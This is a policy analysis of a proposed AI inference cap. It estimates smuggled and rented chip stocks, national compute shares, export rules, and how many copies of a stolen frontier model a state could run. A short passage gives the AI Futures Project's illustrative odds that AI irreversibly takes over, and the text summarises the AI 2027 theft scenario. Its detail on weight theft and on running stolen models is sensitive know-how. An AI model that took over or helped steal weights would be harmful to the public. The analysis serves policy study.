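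Enforcement has become stricter at the same time, which makes the effect of looser rules even harder to isolate. Congress gave the Commerce Department's export-control bureau an extra $44 million, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, up from a budget of $191 million in 2025. The department has announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to five more countries. Taiwan has also come under scrutiny, and on 4 December Nvidia disclosed that it was re-evaluating certain shipments there, according to *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

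If smuggling stopped at the end of 2025, the smuggled stock of 660,000 H100e would be about 1.2 per cent of a world stock of 57 million at the end of 2026. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, the smuggled stock would reach 1.1 million H100e, or 2 per cent. The smuggled share of the world's compute has therefore probably fallen even if smuggling never slowed.

### What the stock could run

On Epoch AI's assumptions, about 300,000 of the 660,000 smuggled H100e are in H100s, H200s and older chips, and about 360,000 are in Blackwells. The older chips can run about 1.4 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro per H100e. Blackwells can run about 23 in large linked racks, but most of the known smuggled Blackwells are B200s, which usually come in servers of eight. Dividing by SemiAnalysis' factor of 4.4 for such servers gives about five copies per H100e. The whole stock then averages about 3.5 copies per H100e.

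| Smuggled stock | Copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Copies of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1 million | 18,000 to 92,000 |
| 660,000 H100e | 2.3 million | 40,000 to 210,000 |
| 1.6 million H100e | 5.6 million | 98,000 to 510,000 |

The table assumes that every chip works and runs only agents, but some have probably failed. Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems and calls unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure". ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. The lack of support should affect training more than inference, because one faulty server can interrupt thousands of others during training but stops only the copies it was running during inference.

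The practical capacity is much smaller still, because no single buyer has more than a small part of the stock. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. One of the larger reported orders was for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. At the older chips' rate, 300 chips can run about 420 copies of V4 Pro, and 2,400 can run about 3,400. Buyers would probably use those copies mostly for ordinary business.

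The Supermicro case suggests that much larger concentrations are possible. Prosecutors allege that the $510 million of servers entered China in about three weeks, and they could run roughly 100,000 copies of V4 Pro. It is unclear from the charges whether the servers went to one customer or many, which matters more for a cap than the national total.

Only the Chinese state could plausibly pool most of the smuggled chips, by ordering their owners to lend their servers. It would not have to move the servers or build a new data centre, because copies of a trained model can run at separate sites.

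### Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden

Monitors of an inference cap may be able to find chips that were smuggled into China in breach of American law, because China does not prohibit the sale of accelerators that the United States has banned from export. In 2024, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, many with photographs. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS regards those figures as unreliable. C4ADS found some of its cases in Chinese government records.

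Beijing could probably locate many of the smuggled chips if it wanted to, because large clusters need power connections and buildings, and some of the buyers are public universities. A reader of ChinaTalk's analysis pointed to an official speech that puts China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit. The speech is evidence that some Chinese agency keeps a national count, but it's unclear whether the count includes smuggled chips. Some owners may avoid telling the government about them, especially since Beijing began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20.

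American investigators know far less, and usually learn it late. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and prosecutors publicly described the April 2025 orders 20 months later. Epoch AI notes that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting the goods, because one arrest exposes earlier deals. This gives reason to expect better estimates of past smuggling, but late detection does little to enforce an inference cap, because by then an operator could have run automated researchers on the chips for more than a year.

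### A cap with China and a cap without it

If China stays outside a cap, the enforcing states cannot impose it on Chinese operators, however they got their chips. Smuggled chips add to the compute that China has from legal imports and its own factories. Stopping the smuggling would slow the growth of this uncapped stock by about 480,000 H100e a year at the 2025 rate, but would not bring any existing chip under the cap.

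Some of the anti-smuggling measures that CNAS recommends would also provide records that a cap needs. Exporters would notify the government of each export, re-export and change of ownership. Software on new chips would let owners prove that the chips are not in China. These measures work best on chips that have not yet left the factory and would do little about those already in China, whose owners have no reason to install the software.

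If China joined and declared the smuggled chips, inspectors could check the declaration against makers' sales records. For example, a chip that a Malaysian data centre bought and no longer has should appear on the Chinese list. This check would work better if the United States promised not to punish owners who came forward, because declaring a chip would otherwise be evidence of receiving an illegal export.

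China could also declare only part of the stock. Suppose smugglers had delivered 1.6 million H100e and China declared only 290,000. Both numbers lie within Epoch AI's interval, so inspectors could not detect the lie from the estimate alone. The undeclared 1.3 million H100e could run about 4.6 million copies of V4 Pro. To find them, inspectors would have to trace individual chips worldwide, from the factory to their last known owner. That would depend on the cooperation of every country the chips had passed through.

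## Compute in countries outside a cap

Many of those countries also have their own AI chips. A government that stays out of an agreement has no duty to declare its chips or limit what they run, so its companies don't need to hide anything.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company in a second and used by a customer in a third. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips that an American cloud company keeps in Malaysia. Malaysia can inspect the building, the United States can give orders to the owner, and China can give orders to the customer. A cap could apply to chips by location, owner or user, and the share of compute it misses depends on which one it uses.

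Most published figures count compute by where it is located. The newest come from Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, which *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) summarises. The United States acquired 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, because it relies on weaker chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives similar figures for 2025, with about 75 per cent in the United States and less than 5 per cent in the European Union.

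Other measures of China's share differ. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's database of chip owners. The forecast puts China at about 11 per cent of world compute by electricity use but only 5 per cent in H100e, since Chinese hardware needs more power for the same work. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100e in China, or 9 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

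The United States has 72 per cent of the world's compute, China 10 per cent and Europe 5 per cent, which leaves 13 per cent for everyone else. Dividing that remainder takes some guesswork. The table below gives 4 per cent to allies outside Europe, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. It gives the Gulf states 2 per cent, which is probably generous, because 2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2026 would mean they had about a gigawatt in operation. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 GB200s on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt supports about 1.25 million H100e. The last 7 per cent goes to Southeast Asia, India, Brazil and the rest of the world.

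| Coalition | Located outside | H100e outside, end of 2026 | Outside if the cap also follows American firms abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 28 per cent | 16 million | 19 per cent |
| United States with allies | 19 per cent | 11 million | 15 per cent |
| United States with China | 18 per cent | 10 million | 9 per cent |
| United States, China and the Gulf states | 16 per cent | 9 million | 8 per cent |

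The last column assumes that American companies own half of the compute located outside the United States and China. That is a guess, but ownership is concentrated. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If China joined the cap, it could also bind Chinese companies abroad, which would further reduce the figures in the last two rows.

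When compute is counted by location, adding China to the coalition reduces the share outside by about as much as adding all the allies. China's developers are the closest to the American frontier, and a coalition of only the United States and its allies leaves them out. If China is included, the compute outside is mostly in Europe and many smaller holders, none of which has a developer near the frontier. Even the broadest coalition leaves out 9 million H100e, nearly half of what the whole world had at the end of 2025.

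Compute in the Gulf makes little difference to a cap's reach now and may not make much later. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. If all of them were running in 2031, they would account for about 2 per cent of the 370 gigawatts it forecasts for the world. It forecasts that China will have about 15 per cent of that power and the United States a little under 70 per cent.

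These shares could shift by several points within a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold in the past year make up about 60 per cent of all compute ever sold. If the United States keeps acquiring 78 per cent of new compute, its share of the total would be about 75 per cent by the end of 2026.

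### What China can make and buy

Chips lawfully available in China come from Chinese factories and licensed imports. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had produced the equivalent of about 904,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of this total, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. ChinaTalk calculated the H100 equivalents from the chips' rated speeds, which it doubts they fully reach.

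Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts SK Hynix and Micron's combined share of the world market at close to 80 per cent and Samsung's at roughly 20, which leaves almost nothing for Chinese makers. All three sold their 2026 output in advance. Huawei must therefore rely on old stockpiles and on domestic suppliers that are only starting out. The shortage especially hurts inference, which depends heavily on memory speed.

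IFP's estimates imply that China could make only about 250,000 H100e in 2026. That would be less than Huawei's average over the previous two years, which is consistent with Huawei running short of stockpiled parts.

Imports could add far more. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January, officials review applications for such licences case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, check who will use them, including remotely, and certify that American customers have enough chips. The rule also limits exports to half the volume shipped for use in the United States. IFP calculates that this limit allows between 787,000 and one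 million H200s, each equal to one H100e.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. Nvidia made about 250,000 new ones but stopped in early March while it waited for China to approve the imports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that month that the approvals had come and production would restart. Approved orders can still take months to arrive, so the one million figure is best treated as an upper limit.

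If a cap covers only the United States, licensed sales of H200 chips to China move compute outside it. The H200 and the newer B200 use the same type of memory, and IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. Licensed sales would help with a later agreement with China in one way, because the exporter knows how many chips it sold and to whom.

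If China received the full million and made another 250,000 H100e itself, its legal stock would reach about 2.6 million by the end of 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that is right, smuggling adds perhaps one to two million H100e. The total would then be 6 to 8 per cent of the world's stock, so the table's 10 per cent for China is more likely too high than too low.

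### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also use many chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the largest share is in Southeast Asia. This overseas total is the least certain number in ChinaTalk's count. The author simulated plausible sizes for known projects, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones.

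These chips may matter more for inference than you would expect from their number, because many are new. The chips inside China at the end of 2025 could run about 6 million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, if each H20 is as good at inference as an H200 and Huawei's chips match the H200 per H100e. A million H100e of rented Blackwells could run about 5 million copies in servers of eight, or 23 million in large linked racks. Losing access to them could therefore reduce China's capacity to run agents by between almost half and four-fifths.

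Renting chips was generally lawful under an old reading of American export law. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By contrast, BIS (2026) told exporters in guidance of 31 May that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. The difference between renting and buying matters in a dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He called this a breach of the export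 rules, though renting the chips in Thailand might not have been one under the old reading.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closed most of this gap. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide. It also covers a data centre that first bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

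Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units.

threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100e

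The limit of 750 H100e is equivalent to about 300 GB200s, or four racks. At the rates for GB300 racks, that much compute could run about 17,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro or 300 to 1,500 copies of a frontier model. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to share work and data as one system. A Chinese company could stay below it by renting from many unconnected providers. It would need 134 providers to assemble 100,000 H100e, and splitting the compute this way would hamper inference less than training.

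Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is effective against an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips, but much less so against one that is content with the chips it has. Intermediaries could also hide the real customer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba.

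The same article gives the best indication so far of what the rule could do. According to unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Safeguards against distillation had already delayed the release, and one source said the rule could push it into 2027. These forecasts deserve some caution because Chinese companies have an interest in portraying the controls as harmful or harmless, depending on the audience. They also describe a complete loss of access, which the rule might not cause because it has a 750-H100e threshold and a licensing process.

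The rule is useful for an inference cap mainly as a precedent. To comply, a data centre in Malaysia has to find out who its customers' parent companies are and how much compute each customer uses, which is most of what registration requires. But the rule restricts who may rent the chips and does not limit what the chips may run, so a European company could fill the same data centre with automated researchers.

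### Moving inference out of a capped country

A cap in one country also gives companies a reason to leave. They can move their models easily, but would have difficulty finding chips in the new country. A terabyte of weights takes under 15 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit link, and the November rule removed a January 2025 export classification for model weights.

The large American cloud companies could move computing abroad first, since they already run data centres there. OpenAI and Anthropic could rent from them or from local providers. But both would still be American companies, and Congress could write a cap that counts all the compute they use in any country. To escape such a cap, a company would have to transfer its models and much of its staff to a foreign firm, and the government would surely notice. Smaller companies that use open-weight models could leave more easily, as they have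 no secret weights to transfer and may employ only a few people.

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, most companies would have little reason to move customer inference to countries outside the cap, because the floor requires them to do more of it. They would have a reason to move the automated research that the floor displaces.

Relocation could happen quickly if foreign data centres had spare chips, but they had few in early 2026. Nvidia executives said in February that even the company's older chips were sold out in the cloud, according to IFP. The November rule may free up chips by pushing out Chinese tenants. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients as replacements, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7 per cent in November, to $7.19 an hour. If Chinese companies gave up all of their roughly one million rented H100e,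 an American developer could rent more than half as much compute abroad as OpenAI used in December 2025. Washington would have to act on this before imposing a cap, or its own rule would have freed up chips that developers could use to evade the cap.

Building new capacity takes far longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from a project's approval to its first running chips at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, not counting any delay from the war in Iran, and 24 months in the United States. Most other countries take two to three years, and Germany is the slowest of the ten they studied. Waiting for power and permits causes much of the delay. A million H100e in GB200 systems would need about 800 megawatts, and few places have that much spare power with a grid connection ready. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States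 $543 million, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A company trying to escape a cap would therefore look for a site that is already running, even if power were cheaper elsewhere.

New chips are also scarce. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and in November 2025 its chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre production was three times capacity. A new foreign buyer would have to wait behind American companies that booked their supply long ago.

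The United States also controls the vendors. It claims authority over advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sold, and the November rule kept that claim in place. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, partly because of the risk that chips would be diverted. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States, whose shipments only have to be reported. The exclusion makes sense for keeping chips from China, but it favours the companies that an American inference cap would apply to. A government that wanted to prevent relocation would have to remove the exclusion.

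Without the exclusion, the US government could do much to keep new compute from building up outside a cap, even in countries that refused to join. It could do little about chips already installed, and almost nothing about those Huawei makes.

### Whether a pause at home hands China the lead

The AI Futures Project prefers an international agreement but argues that slowing down in the United States alone would still be worthwhile, despite the usual objection to a domestic cap that China would carry on and win. It estimates that the United States leads in capabilities by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

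The group also hopes that China might follow the American example, and that what officials learn at home would help with a later treaty. It argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, so racing ahead could deliver advanced models to China almost as soon as they exist. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

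The estimate of a year can be checked with simple arithmetic. Let the American frontier's speed before the pause be 1.

months to catch up = lead in months ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

If American developers stopped making progress entirely and Chinese developers progressed at half the old American speed, a six-month American lead would last a year.

| Chinese speed after an American halt | Four-month lead | Six-month lead | Eight-month lead |
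|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the old American speed | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |

The answer depends almost entirely on how much China would slow down without American models. Moonshot's forecast of a doubled release interval happens to match the middle row, but it is about losing rented chips, not American models. If losing American models halved the speed again, the bottom row would apply. Zhipu's trouble with GLM-5.5 suggests that copying matters.

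Some evidence points the other way. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Yu (2026) observes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Kimi K3 approached the leading American systems despite Moonshot's limited compute. Mozilla's figures for task length imply that open models, most of them Chinese, would catch up in about three months. A year is a reasonable central guess for how long catching up would take, but a government should plan for six months.

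A cap would normally slow American progress rather than stop it, so China would take longer to catch up than after a halt. If American companies moved at a quarter of their old speed and China moved at half the old American speed, a six-month lead would last two years. But China would probably move faster than after a halt, because it would have more to copy.

A Chinese developer would also find it easier to catch up than to pull ahead, because once it drew level it would have no better model to learn from. China has about a seventh of the compute located in the United States, or a fifth if it keeps its rented chips. American companies would keep their hardware and add to it throughout the pause, so they could resume with a large advantage. The objection rests on the assumption that a lost lead could not be regained, which the difference in compute makes doubtful.

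The plan to speed up again depends on someone noticing in time, which would be hard if a Chinese laboratory kept its best model private. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. If Washington noticed three months late and took three more months to lift the cap, a Chinese project could already be a third of the way through. Having less compute would slow the project, but how much is uncertain.

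The value of delay depends on how dangerous full-speed development would be. As an example, the group supposes a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over if development runs at full speed, and about 40 per cent under strict safety rules that still keep the United States ahead of China. With numbers like these, even a few months of careful work would justify losing some of the lead. Someone who puts the danger at 2 per cent and fears Chinese dominance more would conclude the opposite from the same estimate of the lead.

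The AI Futures Project accepts that pacing at home can gain "at most a year or so", whereas an international agreement might gain years or decades. The objection is therefore strong against an American cap meant to last several years, but much weaker against one of about six months, provided the government watches Chinese progress closely and can lift the cap quickly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

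The United States and China began talking about AI more seriously in the autumn of 2026. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). China's account called for keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements.

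None of this limits compute. A joint cap would need an agreed list of chips, a limit on their use and inspectors both sides accept, and neither government has announced talks on any of these. The incident channel comes closest to verification, but it works only if a government chooses to report its own failures. Relations are also poor on the subject a cap would cover. Yu described the July accusations against Moonshot as a threat to cooperation. The November rule restricts Chinese companies' compute but not American companies', so Beijing could fairly ask whether a cap would be similarly one-sided.

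The AI Futures Project thinks that if two rival states reached an agreement without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because neither could check what the other was running. Preparation would allow ordinary inference to continue, but the group expects agreeing on auditors to be harder between rival states than within one.

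## Stolen frontier weights in a state's data centres

A government outside a cap could steal the weights of a leading American model instead of waiting for its own developers to catch up. It could soon do everything that model can do, and it may already own large, guarded data centres to run it in. Limits on training would come too late, because the developer would already have trained the model. A cap on inference in the United States wouldn't cover that government's chips, and only a limit on those chips would restrict how many copies it runs.

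### What a thief gets

The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*), so stealing them is difficult but possible. A successful thief does not need the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training takes. The thief can also retrain the model to remove the developer's restraints.

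Besides the weights, the thief needs only chips for inference and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) to run the model, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, many more employees have to know it, and the thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

*China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. Stealing a model already on sale would therefore gain China roughly seven months, and stealing an unreleased one would gain more. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had a model, "Model 2", that was stronger than its Mythos 5 and that the company had no plans to release.

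Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a thief would not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, and considers states the most worrying thieves. A state that used the model only for its own research would offer no product for outsiders to examine, so the victim might never recognise its model at work.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and asked the experts what each group could do. Each of the five security levels (SL) corresponds to one of these groups.

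| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Capable groups that make little effort against this target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations |
| SL5 | Leading states' top-priority operations |

The top two security levels differ mainly in how high a priority the attacker places on stealing the weights. A company could block a state's routine spying for years and still lose its best model once that state's leaders decided they needed it. Even SL5 offers only a plausible chance of stopping such an attempt.

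AI companies don't publish their position on this scale, as a speaker notes in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI. Anthropic comes fairly close in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which covers its position in 2026. The company hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it can't assure any specific level of protection against future attackers.

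The "most attackers" covered by Anthropic's security commitments do not include a state that singles out Anthropic. The policy text quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but in May 2025 it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The paper argues that Anthropic probably doesn't meet even this standard, since corporate spies would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

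*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, rates frontier companies' security at roughly SL3, which would not stop a state. The AI Futures Project also considers American companies far from secure against states. Both are outsiders' judgements, but they fit what Anthropic has published about its own security standard.

The companies do not expect to close the gap quickly. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but under its published dates such models could arrive months before the main security work is finished. Its staff also doubt that isolated networks, which would cut the most sensitive work off from outside connections, are feasible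 within one to two years.

Competition is part of the difficulty. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said that one company might find some later safeguards impossible to implement alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. The new policy recommends SL4 to the industry, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

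The highest level, SL5, is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls and sets a target of 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. Nevo, who also led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

### The record of theft

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND knows of one leading model whose weights leaked irretrievably, and perhaps a second. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, but neither report concerns state espionage.

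The confirmed thefts involve other secrets. Toner lists three:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about Google's AI chips. Mahmood gives the total as more than 2,000 pages and the verdict as guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.
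- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

Anthropic accidentally exposed more than 500,000 lines of source code for about three hours, and some OpenAI customers briefly saw unreleased models in a menu, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Neither lapse released any weights, but in both cases an ordinary mistake got past the company's controls.

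Distillation is the best-documented way Chinese companies copy American models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large distillation campaigns. MeriTalk reports that the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). But distillation copies a model's answers, and Toner says it can't deliver the model itself.

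The most serious allegation, that states regularly steal frontier weights, is also the least documented. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe this, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, but he named no model, date or thief. If Chinese developers had been receiving stolen weights, some of their models should have suddenly caught up with the frontier, but they have stayed several months behind since 2023. This is some evidence against commercial use of stolen weights, but almost no evidence on whether a government is using them secretly.

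The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder may go unnoticed and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. Investigators may also know of a crime long before the public does. Prosecutors took 20 months to publicly describe the Megaspeed orders of April 2025. With the same delay, a theft of weights from that month would only now be becoming public.

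### A stolen model on 100,000 H100e

Suppose a state devotes 100,000 H100e to a stolen frontier model. That is about 4 per cent of the legal stock China could have by the end of 2026. In large racks of GB300s, this much compute could run 40,000 to 200,000 copies of the model. A state under export controls would probably have a worse mix of chips, such as the older chips and eight-chip Blackwell servers that smugglers brought into China. With that mix, the same amount of compute could run 6,000 to 32,000 copies.

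The copies also need chips for experiments. If the state sets aside half of the chips for this, it can still run 3,000 to 16,000 copies, with 3 to 17 H100e for each copy's experiments. That is a lot for an automated researcher, because a frontier model takes so much hardware to run that few copies share the chips set aside.

Software would slow the state down at first. Developers tune the software that runs a model to the model's design and to their own chips, and a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get that software. For instance, speculative decoding relies on a small companion model, and without that technique the state would lose a speedup of 1.6 to 2 times. Engineers would also have to adapt the model to any Huawei chips. If these problems limited the state to a third of the developer's speed, it could run 1,000 to 5,300 copies.

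| Stage | Copies running |
|---|---|
| All the chips run the model | 6,000 to 32,000 |
| Half the chips go to experiments | 3,000 to 16,000 |
| The software reaches a third of the victim's speed | 1,000 to 5,300 |
| Engineers fix the software | 3,000 to 16,000 |

The factor of three is a guess, and the loss would be temporary. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe as largely guesswork, China steals an American model and runs it on a mixture of chips, some of which lack Nvidia's programming tools. The stolen model helps recover the lost performance, and within about a month the Chinese project uses its chips nearly as well as the Americans do. A month seems optimistic for a model that no one on the project has run before. But Chinese engineers already serve models with trillions of parameters, so it would be surprising if they needed a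 year.

Staffing would limit the project less than software would. If one person can supervise twenty copies of the model, 16,000 copies need 800 supervisors. A large state can find 800 trustworthy engineers, though each one might reveal the project.

Without the victim's training methods, the state could run just as many copies of the stolen model, but they would achieve less. The weights contain no record of the data or the sequence of steps that produced them. The state could adjust the stolen model, but to build a better one it would have to use its own methods, have the copies rediscover the victim's, or steal those too. Toner points out that an algorithmic secret can be as short as a single sentence, and a later RAND report finds such insights far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A state capable of stealing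 the weights probably has some of the methods already.

The state might gain little or nothing by stealing weights for work that a weaker model can do with more tokens. The same 100,000 H100e could run about 350,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is free, so the hardware needed for each stolen copy could instead run about 11 to 58 copies of an open model. Ruiloba Portilla found that a weaker model needed fourteen times as many tokens, which is within that range. Ord similarly argues that weights matter less when inference is the main cost.

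Stealing the weights is worthwhile when an open model can't do the task however long it runs, and choosing good research directions may be such a task. The state could also use both models, with a few thousand copies of the stolen one planning and checking while open models do the routine work. It could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models, and no provider would be watching the state for suspicious accounts.

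### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen model starts to fall behind as soon as the victim trains a better one. At the doubling time Mozilla gives for closed models, after 5.5 months the victim's newest model would handle tasks twice as long as the stolen copy could, and after 11 months it would handle tasks four times as long.

Free models would catch up with the stolen copy too.

months of advantage over free models = months from theft to the model's release + lag of open models

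If spies stole a model two months before its release and open models trailed by five months, as V4 Pro did on AISI's short hacking tasks, the state would have a better model than any it could download for free for about seven months. It would spend at least the first month getting the software to work.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders worry about this problem. Their spies can probably manage only one theft, because the American company will notice and tighten its security. Stealing early would get them a weaker model, but if they wait, security might become too tight to steal one at all. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By March, the American company has used thousands of copies of Agent-2 to create Agent-3. The story illustrates the problem well, but it isn't evidence of how long a real copy would stay useful. The thief in the story also has about two million H100e, twenty times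 as many as in the example above.

A cap on the victim removes most of this decay. If American progress slowed to a quarter of its previous speed, the victim's models would take 22 months to double their task length instead of 5.5. If progress stopped, the stolen copy would stay level with the best American model for as long as the halt lasted. Open models might still catch up within three to eight months, and others could then download models as good as the state's stolen copy. But if an agreement also stopped new open releases, the state would keep its advantage over everyone else who lacked a frontier model for as long as the agreement lasted.

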